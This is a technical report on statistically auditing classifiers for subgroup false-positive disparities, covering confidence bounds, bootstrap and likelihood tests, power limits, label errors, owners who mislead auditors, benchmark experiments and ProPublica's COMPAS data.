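Kearns and colleagues prove a general version of this, called uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the signed violation v̂ in a random sample of n people is close to the violation v in the population, for every subgroup in G and every mixture D of classifiers from H at the same time:

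$$|\hat v(g,D)-v(g,D)|\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_H+d_G+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the two classes, which limit how many ways each class can divide the people in a file. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound includes d_H because a designer may have used the same file to choose the classifier. If the auditor tests one fixed classifier on fresh data, the bound depends on d_G but not d_H.

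For a fixed classifier and a finite list of subgroups, the constants are easy to work out. The signed violation is an average of n scores, each between −FPR and 1 − FPR. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that such an average is wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Adding up this chance over all |G| subgroups and setting the total to δ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|G|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This treats the overall FPR as known, and estimating it adds some further error. With δ = 5%, the margins are:

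| People in the file | 9 subgroups | 56 million subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 138,554 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The second row uses the size of the census dataset in which Němeček and colleagues counted 56 million conjunctions. The margin less than doubles when the audit searches all of them instead of nine. In either case, a file of 10,000 people is too small to guarantee a result at a tolerance of 0.01.

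The structure of G still matters. In the example with 1,000 equally treated groups, suppose G also contained every union of those groups. The auditor could then combine all the groups whose rates happened to be above average. Together, these groups would have about 1,120 more false positives than expected at the overall rate. The auditor would measure a violation of 0.011, although the true violation is zero.

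Weighting by subgroup size makes a uniform bound possible because it offsets the extra noise in small groups. A subgroup with share α has about nα negatives in the file, so the error in its measured FPR is of order 1/√(nα). Multiplying by α gives √(α/n), which is at most 1/√n.

To get the unweighted gap, the auditor has to divide by α again. In the census-sized file, a subgroup with α = 0.001 has about 139 negatives. Dividing the margin of 0.009 by 0.001 gives 9, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. But if the auditor had tested only this subgroup and its FPR was 20%, the standard error would have been only about 3.4 percentage points.

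### Bootstrap bounds that fit each group

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds on unweighted gaps that hold for all groups at once and are much tighter for groups of moderate size. The auditor needs only the model's predictions on a file that the designer did not use for training. To audit false-positive rates, the auditor keeps the negatives, scores each person 1 if the classifier flags them and 0 if it does not, and compares each group's average with the overall average. The procedure then estimates how wrong these gaps could be:

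1. Draw a new file of the same size from the audit file, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each group, calculate how far its gap in the new file is from its gap in the original.
3. Multiply each difference by the group's share of the original file and its share of the new one, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, written t*.

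Each round records the worst error across all groups, so t* accounts for the whole search. It also accounts for the overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. For a group that makes up a share p of the file, the lower bound on its gap is the measured gap minus t*/p².

The multiplication in step 3 stops tiny groups from determining the maximum, but dividing by p² then gives small groups very loose bounds. A group with 1% of the negatives gets a correction 100 times as large as a group with 10%, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would be only about 3.2 times as wide. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the errors before taking the maximum, so that the correction shrinks with group size as an ordinary interval does. This works down to a minimum share, which they set at 1% in their experiments. Below that share, the correction again grows as 1/p², so a group with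 0.1% of the negatives gets a correction 100 times as large as one with 1%. The rescaling also loosens the bounds for the largest groups somewhat.

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. One simulation measured squared prediction error on 100 to 1,600 records. The rescaled bounds had a nominal confidence of 90%, but they held for all groups in only 81% to 89% of trials.

### Certifying and flagging

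Cherian and Candès usually use "certifying" a group to mean establishing that the model performs adequately on it, for example that its FPR is at most five percentage points above average. Flagging a group means declaring that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. Kearns and colleagues use "certificate" in almost the opposite sense, to mean a proof that a classifier fails.

For certification, the auditor must keep the chance of even one false certificate below a set level. Flagging has a weaker guarantee, which limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Cherian and Candès justify the weaker guarantee by arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness.

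The auditor can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of m groups, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and flags the first k groups. If 50 of 1,000 groups are flagged at a rate of 10%, the cut-off is 0.005, which is 50 times as high as Bonferroni's.

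The four-cell example shows how the two declarations relate. The classifier h₁ from the start of the report wrongly flags 18 of the 50 negative black men and 6 of the 50 negatives in each other cell, for an overall FPR of 18%. The tolerance is five percentage points above the overall rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses normal approximations instead of the bootstrap, and its upper bounds use a Bonferroni correction for eight groups at 5%.

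| Group | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +18 | 5.5 | 0.009 | +31.7 | Flag |
| Men; black people | +6 | 2.7 | 0.36 | +12.7 | Neither |
| Each other cell | −6 | 4.2 | 0.995 | +4.6 | Certify |
| Women; white people | −6 | 2.7 | over 0.99 | +0.7 | Certify |

With eight groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0125. The p-value for black men is the smallest and meets this threshold, so the auditor flags them. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would require a p-value of at most 0.00625 and would miss them. For men and for black people, the file has too little data to support either declaration.

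The proof of the flagging guarantee covers yes-or-no outcomes such as false positives, even when groups overlap. It assumes that the auditor knows the overall rate, but in practice the auditor estimates that rate from the same data. In 1,000 trials on census data, including tasks that broke this assumption, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit. Cherian and Candès also applied the method to false-positive rates in COMPAS, and it flagged mainly groups of people under 25.

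### When a pass means too little data

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a method that needs no resampling. The auditor gives every record a weight and calculates how unequal the weights must be for the gap in the weighted data to equal a proposed value. If they must be very unequal, the proposed value is implausible. The resulting statistic has a known distribution in large samples, so the auditor can read a p-value from a standard table.

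Their simulations measured squared prediction error. With 2,000 records and two groups, nominal 95% regions contained the true disparities in 94.8% of runs, compared with 90.0% for the bootstrap without rescaling. With 4,000 records and ten groups, the simulation took 28 minutes instead of 50, and a simplified version of the method took about two seconds.

Tang and colleagues' certificate of fairness is weaker than the one Cherian and Candès issue. They certify a model whenever their test fails to reject the hypothesis that every disparity is zero, and a test on a small sample often fails to reject it. Suppose a classifier with an overall FPR of 20% wrongly flags three of a group's five negatives. The one-sided p-value is 0.058, so the group passes at the 5% level despite a measured FPR of 60%. A company can therefore improve its chances of certification by supplying less data, as it can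 under Himmelreich and colleagues' "optimist's" rule.

Their flagging procedure avoids this problem because it requires positive evidence that a gap exceeds a tolerance and uses Benjamini–Hochberg to limit false flags. They audited precision when they applied it to COMPAS, although two of the paper's figure captions refer to false-positive rates.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* defines "violation certification" as showing that a disparity exceeds the tolerance. It contrasts this with "sensitivity screening", which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations. One simulation divided 1,000 records among 26 groups, about 38 in each, and set a tolerance of 0.25 on simulated scores with a standard deviation of 1. All procedures had a target false-flag rate of 5%.

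| Procedure | Audits with a false flag, no disparity anywhere | Audits with a false flag, every group exactly at the tolerance | Share of violations found, every group 0.25 above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation certification | 0% | 5% | 29% |
| Screening | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| More sensitive screening | 30% | 90% | 59% |

The basic screening test found only slightly more violations than certification and raised far more false alarms, partly because of its design. One component of the test statistic comes from differences between pairs of people in the same group. These differences average zero whatever the group's disparity, so the component adds noise, and even in a very large file the test raises an alert for about 5% of groups well inside the tolerance. An auditor who screens 1,000 fairly treated groups without correcting for the number of groups could expect about 50 alerts.

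The result of an audit can also depend on the tolerance chosen. In COMPAS, the certification method found a gap in precision of at least 2.5 percentage points between black and white defendants, with 90% confidence. This establishes a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

### Groups too small to test

For some group sizes, no audit result could be evidence of a disparity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone", and defines the resolution limit as the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a group of a given size.

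Ferrara and colleagues calculated these limits for selection rates. If 30% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must get one before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The minimum rises to 8 if the overall share is 40%, and to 9 if it is 50%. The same numbers apply to false positives in a group with 10 negatives, but only if that group is tested alone. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups and an overall FPR of 30%, all 10 negatives would have to be false positives. At an overall FPR of 40%, even 10 out of 10 would not be significant.

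The next table shows roughly how many negatives a group needs for an 80% chance of detection when the overall FPR is 20% and the risk of any false alarm is 5%.

| True FPR in the group | One group tested | 1,000 groups | 56 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 420 | 1,480 | 3,070 |
| 30% | 110 | 380 | 780 |
| 40% | 30 | 100 | 200 |

Testing millions of groups multiplies the number of people needed in each group by about seven, and halving the gap to be detected multiplies it by about four. Most groups defined by many attributes at once contain far fewer people than this.

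Fixed thresholds on the measured gap work badly for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times and audited selection rates in each split. For one small group, a fixed threshold of 10 points indicated a violation in roughly half of the splits, while their significance test gave the same result in all 20. They also found that no single cut-off on the size-weighted violation separated the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

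*KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, does not test groups below a minimum size, and it calculates what differences in true-positive rates the audit could detect. It does not treat an underpowered estimate as evidence that there is no disparity. For the groups it does test, it shuffles group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and compares the observed gap with the gaps after shuffling. An audit of false-positive rates could run the same test among actual negatives.

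A designer can also build the resolution limit into training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces SAFER, a penalty that applies mainly to subgroup gaps larger than about 1.96 standard errors. Training holds this threshold fixed at each step, so it cannot lower the penalty by making the estimate less certain. A small additional term applies to every subgroup.

The main experiments measured gaps in true-positive rates on five datasets. They compared methods at settings that at least halved the average "significant excess", the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. On census income data, SAFER had a log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary penalty on every measured gap. The advantage was smaller on the other four datasets, and on German credit data the losses were almost equal, at 0.535 and 0.536. The credit data still give the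 clearest evidence for using the significance threshold. Almost no gap there was significant, and when the researchers removed the threshold and applied a strong penalty, log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as predicting a probability of 50% for everybody.

These comparisons favour SAFER to some extent, because the fairness score excludes the same uncertain gaps as the penalty. The score's intervals are also not corrected for the number of groups, so with 228 subgroups about 11 could show an excess by chance. More seriously, as the paper acknowledges, a real disparity in a small subgroup may never become significant. SAFER then does little to reduce it. The paper outlines an extension to false-positive rates but does not test it in its main results.

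### Audits that choose their queries

An auditor who can query the model does not have to wait for a larger file. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes queries that each contain one person from every group. The model's owner reveals only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1 if only the first person gets a positive label, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same label.

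If the auditor draws each person at random from their group, the average answer equals the difference between the groups' selection rates. How the auditor pairs people does not matter, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. To measure a gap in false-positive rates, the auditor would need a pool of people known to be negatives. If each pair consisted of a black man and a white man who were both negatives, the average answer under h₁ would be 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24.

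The auditor starts with a class of possible comparison functions, discards every function that contradicts an answer, and asks only about people on whom the remaining functions disagree, because the other answers can already be inferred. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, or about 10,000 per group for an error of one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. The active method's bound on queries grows only with log(1/ε) once ε is small, provided that two measures of the class's complexity are finite. Ajarra and Basu also prove that the number of queries must depend on this complexity for any active method.

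The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true comparison function and that the answers are consistent. A randomised classifier that makes a fresh draw for each query violates the second assumption. One unusual draw can make the auditor permanently discard the true function.

### Wrong and missing labels

Confidence bounds account for the error from sampling people but not for errors in the records, and collecting more records with the same fault only narrows the interval around a wrong number.

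The next table starts from h₁ and compares the 50 negative black men with the 150 other negatives. Each row after the first introduces one fault.

| Fault in the file | FPR, black men | FPR, everyone else | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 12.0% | 24.0 |
| Random errors swap the group labels of 10 black men and 10 others | 31.2% | 13.6% | 17.6 |
| Half of the unflagged negatives have no group label | 52.9% | 21.4% | 31.5 |
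| Half of the flagged negatives have no true label | 22.0% | 6.4% | 15.6 |
| The file has true labels for a third of flagged black men and two-thirds of other flagged negatives | 15.8% | 8.3% | 7.5 |
| 6 wrongly flagged black men appear as having the trait | 27.3% | 12.0% | 15.3 |
| 10 black men with the trait, 8 of them flagged, appear as negatives | 43.3% | 12.0% | 31.3 |

Random errors in group labels mix the groups and shrink the measured FPR gap, but errors related to the classifier's decisions can enlarge it. Suppose an auditor guesses race from neighbourhood, and the classifier also relies on neighbourhood. Black people in mostly white areas are then less likely to be flagged, and the auditor counts them as white, which makes the black group's measured FPR too high. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* leaves audits without protected attributes as an open problem.

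Missing labels of either kind follow a simple rule. Let r be the chance that the usable file includes a flagged negative, divided by the chance that it includes an unflagged one. Then

$$\frac{\text{measured FPR}}{1-\text{measured FPR}}=r\times\frac{\text{true FPR}}{1-\text{true FPR}}.$$

If r is the same in every group, groups with equal true rates still have equal measured rates, but the measured size of any real gap changes. If r differs between groups, the file can show a gap where none exists or hide a real one. In the four-cell example, the two measured rates would be equal if r for black men were about a quarter of its value for everyone else.

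This matters whenever a decision affects which outcomes people can observe. Courts never learn whether a detained defendant would have reoffended, so flagged negatives are often missing from the data and r is below 1. If judges release flagged white defendants more often than flagged black defendants, r is lower for black defendants and the measured gap understates the harm to them. Fraud detection can have the opposite problem. If investigators check only flagged claims, every honest claimant they confirm is a false positive, and the measured FPR is 100% in every group. Investigators can fix this by also checking a random sample of unflagged claims.

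Errors in the true labels can bias the gap in either direction, as the last two rows show. If police watch flagged people more closely and wrongly record some of them as reoffenders, the audit counts those false positives as true positives, and the measured FPR falls. If police miss crimes, some people who reoffended are recorded as negatives. The classifier correctly flags many of them, but the audit counts them as false positives. A group whose crimes police detect less often can therefore appear worse treated than it is.

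### What the owner can hide

An auditor with only query access depends on the owner's answers. Ajarra and Basu consider an owner who watches the auditor's running estimate and starts to falsify answers when the estimate shows a disparity. Their defence replaces each query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. It requires that the owner falsify each answer with probability below one half, whatever has happened before, and that similar people usually get the same honest answer.

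The number of queries needed rises steeply with the share of answers the owner falsifies. Suppose an audit would need 1,000 honest answers, and similar queries have a different honest answer 10% of the time. For a 5% risk of failure, the formula requires replacing each original query with 110 queries if the owner falsifies 20% of answers, and with about 3,300 if the owner falsifies 40%.

An owner who recognises the audit can mislead the auditor by answering every query from a second, fairer model. The answers will be consistent, and the auditor will correctly measure a model that the owner does not use on the public. Queries alone cannot expose this, however many there are. The auditor needs decisions from outside the query interface, such as letters that applicants received, to compare with the query answers for the same people.

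The owner could also change the model after the audit. An earlier method by Yan and Zhang, which Ajarra and Basu describe, offers some protection. It rules out candidate models until all that remain have the same gap in selection rates on the auditor's pool. The owner then cannot switch to a candidate with a different gap without contradicting an earlier answer. But the same answers may let the auditor, or anyone who obtains them, copy the model. Ajarra and Basu use queries that reveal less, because an answer of 0 does not show whether the model flagged both people or neither. They prove that choosing a small set of such queries that identifies the model is computationally hard in the worst case.

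Queries show how the model would label a person, but they don't show whom the owner screens, which people are true negatives, or how often staff overrule the model. If the owner supplies that information, small omissions can change the audit's result. In the 400-person file, deleting 14 rows for wrongly flagged black men leaves 4 false positives among 36 negatives. The measured FPR for black men falls from 36% to 11%, just below the 12% of every other cell.

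## Controlled experiments on benchmark data

A benchmark dataset is a fixed, public set of records with known true labels, so researchers can compare classifiers trained on it under the same conditions. In 2018, two teams used benchmark datasets to test the game between Learner and Auditor. Agarwal and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient with two to four broad groups, and Kearns and colleagues ran fictitious play with families of subgroups too large to list.

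### Broad groups

Agarwal and colleagues used four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender; in a second version, gender and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (black and white defendants) |
| Law School | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (black and white students) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

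They trained on a random 75% of each file and measured error and disparity on the rest. The Learner used logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The tolerance ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

The experiment included an unconstrained classifier and three older methods. Post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions in each group. Reweighting gives some training records more weight than others, and relabelling changes the labels of training records near the decision boundary. Both are designed for demographic parity, so post-processing was the only older method for equalised odds, the criterion that includes equal false-positive rates.

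Almost every method greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the relative increase in error was largest on the Dutch census data. Exponentiated gradient generally matched or beat the other methods. Post-processing reduced disparities on the test data to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error was sometimes higher than that of exponentiated gradient at a similarly small disparity. However, two methods' true disparities may differ even when the difference is undetectable on the test data, and a method can be more accurate simply because it leaves slightly more disparity.

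The advantage over post-processing did not appear in a larger test. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets, and addresses two confounding factors in earlier comparisons. A trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates is Pareto-optimal if no available model improves one without worsening the other. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any Pareto-optimal trade-off. A designer with only a few groups may therefore not need the game to get the best available accuracy.

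Exponentiated gradient, Agarwal and colleagues' method, still has a practical advantage over post-processing because it needs the protected attribute only during training, while post-processing needs it when making decisions. But their experiments gave every method the attribute at both stages, so the results don't show how much accuracy exponentiated gradient loses when the attribute is unavailable for decisions. Post-processing also becomes impractical when the number of subgroups is very large, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* points out.

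Boubekraoui and colleagues retested exponentiated gradient in 2026 using ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest. They used logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 borrowers), with one protected attribute in each. They plotted the F1 score against three fairness measures for each dataset, which gave nine comparisons. Exponentiated gradient produced a Pareto-optimal result in eight of them with equalised odds and in six with demographic parity. On Adult, the demographic-parity version had larger gaps in error rates than the unconstrained model.

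The retest is only indirect evidence about false positives. One of the three measures averages the signed gaps in false-positive and true-positive rates. If one group's false-positive rate is ten points higher and its true-positive rate is ten points lower, the gaps cancel and the measure is zero.

### Subgroup constraints on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues used smaller datasets with more protected attributes. The last column gives the error of a classifier that assigns everyone the more common label.

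| Dataset | Records | Features | Protected attributes | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 128 | 18, mostly racial | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | 10 | 4: race, income, age, gender | 0.49 |
| Student | 396 | 30 | 5, covering age, gender, relationships and alcohol use | 0.47 |
| Adult | 2,021 | 14 | 3: age, race, gender | 0.50 |

Both players used linear threshold functions and found them by regression. The Learner could use every feature, but the Auditor could use only the protected ones.

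In Communities and Crime, each record is a US community, and the task is to predict whether its rate of violent crime is among the highest 30%. A false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels high-crime. Without a fairness constraint, the error rate was 0.12 and the largest violation the Auditor found was 0.026. Fictitious play reduced the violation to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate to 0.16. The worst-treated subgroup's surplus or shortfall of false positives therefore fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10, while the classifier made about 80 more mistakes overall.

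Kearns and colleagues describe this as cutting a 26-point gap in false-positive rates to less than 5 points for a subgroup with 10% of the population. That is correct only if the subgroup's negatives are 10% of the population, because α counts only negatives. About 70% of the communities are negatives, so a subgroup with 10% of the communities and the same share of negatives has an α of 0.07, and a violation of 0.026 means a gap of 37 points. For a subgroup whose negatives are half of all communities, the same violation means a gap of only 5.2 points. The size of the worst-treated subgroup's gap therefore can't be determined from the violation alone.

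Further reductions add many more mistakes relative to the disparity they remove. In the first experiment on this dataset, which Kearns and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced the algorithm, the error was about 0.21 when the Auditor could find no remaining violation. Going from 0.16 to 0.21 adds about 100 mistakes and removes a surplus or shortfall of fewer than 10 false positives. The earlier reduction added about two mistakes for each false positive of surplus or shortfall it removed.

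The increase in error needed to reduce the violation varied between datasets. On Student, the violation fell to zero with about two percentage points more error, or roughly eight more mistakes among 396 students. On Law School, error rose at a nearly constant rate as the violation fell. On Adult, error rose slowly over some ranges of the violation and quickly over others.

### Whether parity for marginal groups is enough

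An algorithm that equalises false-positive rates only for marginal groups might also equalise them for subgroups by accident. To test this, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that constrained only marginal groups, then ran the subgroup Auditor on those classifiers.

On Communities and Crime, Adult and Student, these classifiers had larger subgroup violations than classifiers of similar accuracy trained with fictitious play. On Law School, the two methods did almost equally well. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain the exception, since Law School has four and Adult, where the difference was large, has three.

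Reducing violations for marginal groups also reduced subgroup violations on every dataset except Student, though by less than fictitious play did. On Student, the two kinds of violation had no consistent relationship. The marginal method's lowest subgroup violation there was 0.002, with more than three points of extra error, while fictitious play reached zero with about two points.

Fairness gerrymandering can therefore happen unintentionally on real data, but the experiment leaves its size uncertain. The marginal algorithm needs discrete groups, so Kearns and colleagues split each continuous attribute at its mean. One marginal group might be the communities with an above-average share of black residents, whereas the subgroup Auditor could use any cut-off, such as the 5% of communities with the highest share. So some of the remaining violations may come from finer cut-offs on one attribute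 rather than from combinations of attributes.

The measurement also favours fictitious play, because it uses the same regression method that served as the Auditor during training. Fictitious play had already removed the violations this method tends to find. In a few cases, the marginal method still did slightly better on subgroup fairness. Kearns and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect learning methods, since it could not happen if both algorithms found exact solutions.

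More recently, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also reports subgroup gaps in unconstrained neural networks on test data, after correcting for the number of subgroups. Gaps in true-positive rates were statistically significant for about 61 of 221 subgroups on Adult, about 27 of 35 on COMPAS, and, on average, fewer than one of 31 on German Credit. These audits did not test whether constraints on marginal groups would have removed the gaps.

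### Convergence

When regression replaced the perfect players, fictitious play behaved differently on different datasets. On Communities and Crime, error and violation swung widely at first. Most runs had flattened out by 6,000 rounds, and most but not all had roughly converged by 8,000. Runs on Law School also took thousands of rounds.

On Adult, the algorithm had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. The error was still oscillating, the violation was very noisy, and a looser tolerance did not reliably lead to a lower error. Student also converged less well than Communities and Crime or Law School. Adult has the fewest protected attributes of the four datasets, so a large family of subgroups can't be the main reason for the failure. Kearns and colleagues suspect that the imperfect regressions caused it.

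Four runs on Communities and Crime show how the tolerance affects play between the Learner and the Auditor. The runs were identical until the violation first fell below one of the tolerances. With tolerances of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, the violation soon approached the tolerance and then crossed it repeatedly as the Learner reduced error and the Auditor responded. With a tolerance of 0.022, an early correction pushed the violation far below the tolerance, and it took many rounds to rise again.

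Kearns and colleagues still found the unconverged runs useful. They collected the error and violation from every round at every tolerance and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both measures. This gives a designer a range of models to choose from even when the algorithm doesn't converge. But it doesn't rule out the existence of a much better model, and a model that ranks best among many thousands on one dataset may rank there partly because of chance features of that dataset.

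### A brute-force check in two dimensions

All the violations reported in these experiments are lower bounds, because regression may miss a worse-treated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime by protecting only two attributes, the percentages of white and black residents. They defined subgroups by giving each attribute a coefficient between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and including a community if its weighted sum was at least zero. This produced 400 subgroups, few enough to measure every one in each round, though regression still chose the subgroups that the Learner had to respond to.

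The unconstrained classifier had a maximum violation of 0.028, and 245 of the 400 subgroups had violations above 0.02. Subgroups with relatively many white and few black residents had too many false positives, and those with the opposite make-up had too few. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, with a higher false-positive rate in mostly black communities, and by round 13 it had switched back. The swings then became smaller. By round 1,301, every subgroup's violation was below 0.0028, a tenth of the initial maximum.

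In this case, training against the subgroups that regression found also removed the violations in the subgroups it could have missed. The check covers fewer than 400 distinct subgroups, because doubling both coefficients leaves the subgroup unchanged and the list therefore contains many duplicates. Fixing the cut-off at zero also leaves out many smaller subgroups, such as the communities with the very highest share of black residents.

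The result doesn't carry over to the full problem with 18 protected attributes, where the same grid would contain about 2.6 × 10²³ subgroups, far too many to check. With more attributes, there are also more combinations that a regression on single attributes can miss, as it did in the four-cell example.

Exact searches by Němeček and colleagues confirm that regression misses some worse-treated subgroups. On their largest census file, the solver took about 1.3 hours to find a larger violation than GerryFair, the software for Kearns and colleagues' method, did.

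### From training data to new people

Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the same records they used for training. They did this to study how the algorithm behaves on a known population, so the results don't show whether the classifiers would treat new people equally. For Communities and Crime, the main term of their sampling bound is about 0.27 before constants and logarithmic factors, because the file has many features and only 1,994 records. A bound that loose can't distinguish a violation of 0.005 from one of 0.026.

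The original Adult and Law School files are much larger, but in each file most people have the same label. Kearns and colleagues randomly discarded records until the two labels were about equally common. This makes error rates easier to compare but changes the size of the violations. About 75% of people in the full Adult data have the negative label, compared with 50% in the reduced version. The same classifier would have the same false-positive rates in both, but its size-weighted violation would be about 1.5 times as large in the full data.

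Each record in the Communities and Crime dataset describes a place, so equal false-positive rates across communities with different racial make-ups do not imply equal rates for the black and white people who live in them. The dataset is useful for testing the algorithm because its 18 continuous attributes define a huge number of subgroups, but it provides little evidence about discrimination against individuals.

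Němeček and colleagues addressed several of these limits in 2026. They drew 20,000 people from each of five California census files, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this with five random samples. They trained linear classifiers with a tolerance of 0.01 for false-positive violations, or 0.005 on the file about moving house. Their solver generates a classifier, searches for a subgroup whose violation exceeds the tolerance, adds a constraint for that subgroup and repeats the process. They gave the solver four hours for each classifier and up to five minutes for each search.

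They then audited all the classifiers on every conjunction of protected attributes:

| Training method | Violation on training data | Violation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, constraints on conjunctions | Within the tolerance | Slightly above it, mostly by less than half |
| Solver, constraints on linear thresholds | Within the tolerance | Usually within it |
| GerryFair | Above it in at least one dataset | Less reliably controlled than with the solver |

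Accuracy was only modestly lower than with an unconstrained classifier, and on some datasets the loss was negligible. This supports Kearns and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers can satisfy subgroup constraints with a reasonable loss of accuracy, and extends it to new people. The solver also returns a single ordinary classifier. In the four-cell example, no single rule better than a coin toss could satisfy the constraints, but census data have enough features for the solver to find one.

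Part of the excess on test data may be due to chance, since a search for the worst conjunction among 10,000 new people tends to pick subgroups with large random deviations. The classifiers with linear-threshold constraints probably did better because they had to satisfy a much broader family of constraints than the final audit checked.

The census files allow up to 56 million conjunctions, but the solver needed constraints for very few of them. The average number of conjunction constraints ranged from 0.8 on the moving-house file to 22.5 on the employment file, and no run used more than 47 constraints of either type. Correcting the worst-treated subgroups evidently also brings most of the others within the tolerance.

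Němeček and colleagues also penalised classifiers for the number of features they used. The penalty removed 54% of the coefficients under conjunction constraints and 76% under linear-threshold constraints, usually with similar accuracy. Under linear-threshold constraints, it often lowered the violation on test data too. Simpler classifiers are less able to fit chance patterns in the training data, which may be why their fairness carried over better.

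GerryFair did worst on the public health insurance dataset, where its accuracy was relatively low and it exceeded the tolerance even on its training data. Němeček and colleagues stopped it after 2,880 rounds, a limit meant to match the solver's four hours, although the runs often took nearly twice as long. On Communities and Crime, fictitious play had needed 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The comparison therefore shows how GerryFair performs within a practical time limit, and more rounds might have improved its results.

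### Richer models

The exact method has so far worked best with simple models. In a preliminary test with one random sample, Němeček and colleagues trained classifiers made of a single "and" rule. Fairness constraints sometimes improved the performance of these classifiers. With three such rules joined by "or", the solver sometimes failed to find an accurate model within four hours.

Exponentiated gradient works with almost any model, but its results depend on which one is used. Boubekraoui and colleagues tested their extended version on seven datasets with more than two labels, using two models built from decision trees. With XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the demographic-parity and equalised-odds versions produced the most Pareto-optimal results. With random forests, which average many separate trees, a method that rebalances the training data did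 best. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that XGBoost responds smoothly to the changing weights on each record, while in a random forest those changes act as noise.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports a harder test, with many small subgroups and separate test data. The table shows whether exponentiated gradient could at least halve an unconstrained neural network's average "significant excess", which is the part of the gaps in true-positive rates that goes beyond sampling error.

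| Dataset | Training records | Subgroups | People with the trait per subgroup, on average | Halved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 5 | No |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 36 | No |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 11 | No |
| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 12 | Yes |
| Census health insurance | 25,000 | 71 | 104 | Yes |

On Adult, exponentiated gradient's lowest average excess was 0.0335, higher than the unconstrained network's 0.0201. It halved the excess on Taiwan Credit and the census data, but its predictions there were poor, with log losses of 0.63 and 0.65, close to the 0.69 from predicting 50% for everyone. The paper's SAFER penalty had log losses of 0.45 and 0.52 on the same datasets.

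These failures don't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' results, which came from larger files and at most four groups. A training file with about five relevant people per subgroup contains little information about the rates the constraints are supposed to equalise. Exponentiated gradient also did not use the same neural network as SAFER, so the type of model may account for some of the difference. On German Credit, the unconstrained network's average excess was only 0.0007, so there was almost nothing to reduce.

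## False-positive gaps measured in systems in use

The COMPAS dataset, which researchers mostly know as a benchmark, comes from a tool that judges were using to decide who should wait for trial in jail. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data for an audit published in 2016. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the findings, and the dispute prompted much of the later work on equal false-positive rates.

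### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit done without access to the software. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

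ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treated any COMPAS score from 5 to 10, the medium and high range, as a positive label. After it removed people with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 defendants remained.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: flagged / not flagged | 805 / 990 | 349 / 1,139 |
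| Reoffended: flagged / not flagged | 1,369 / 532 | 505 / 461 |
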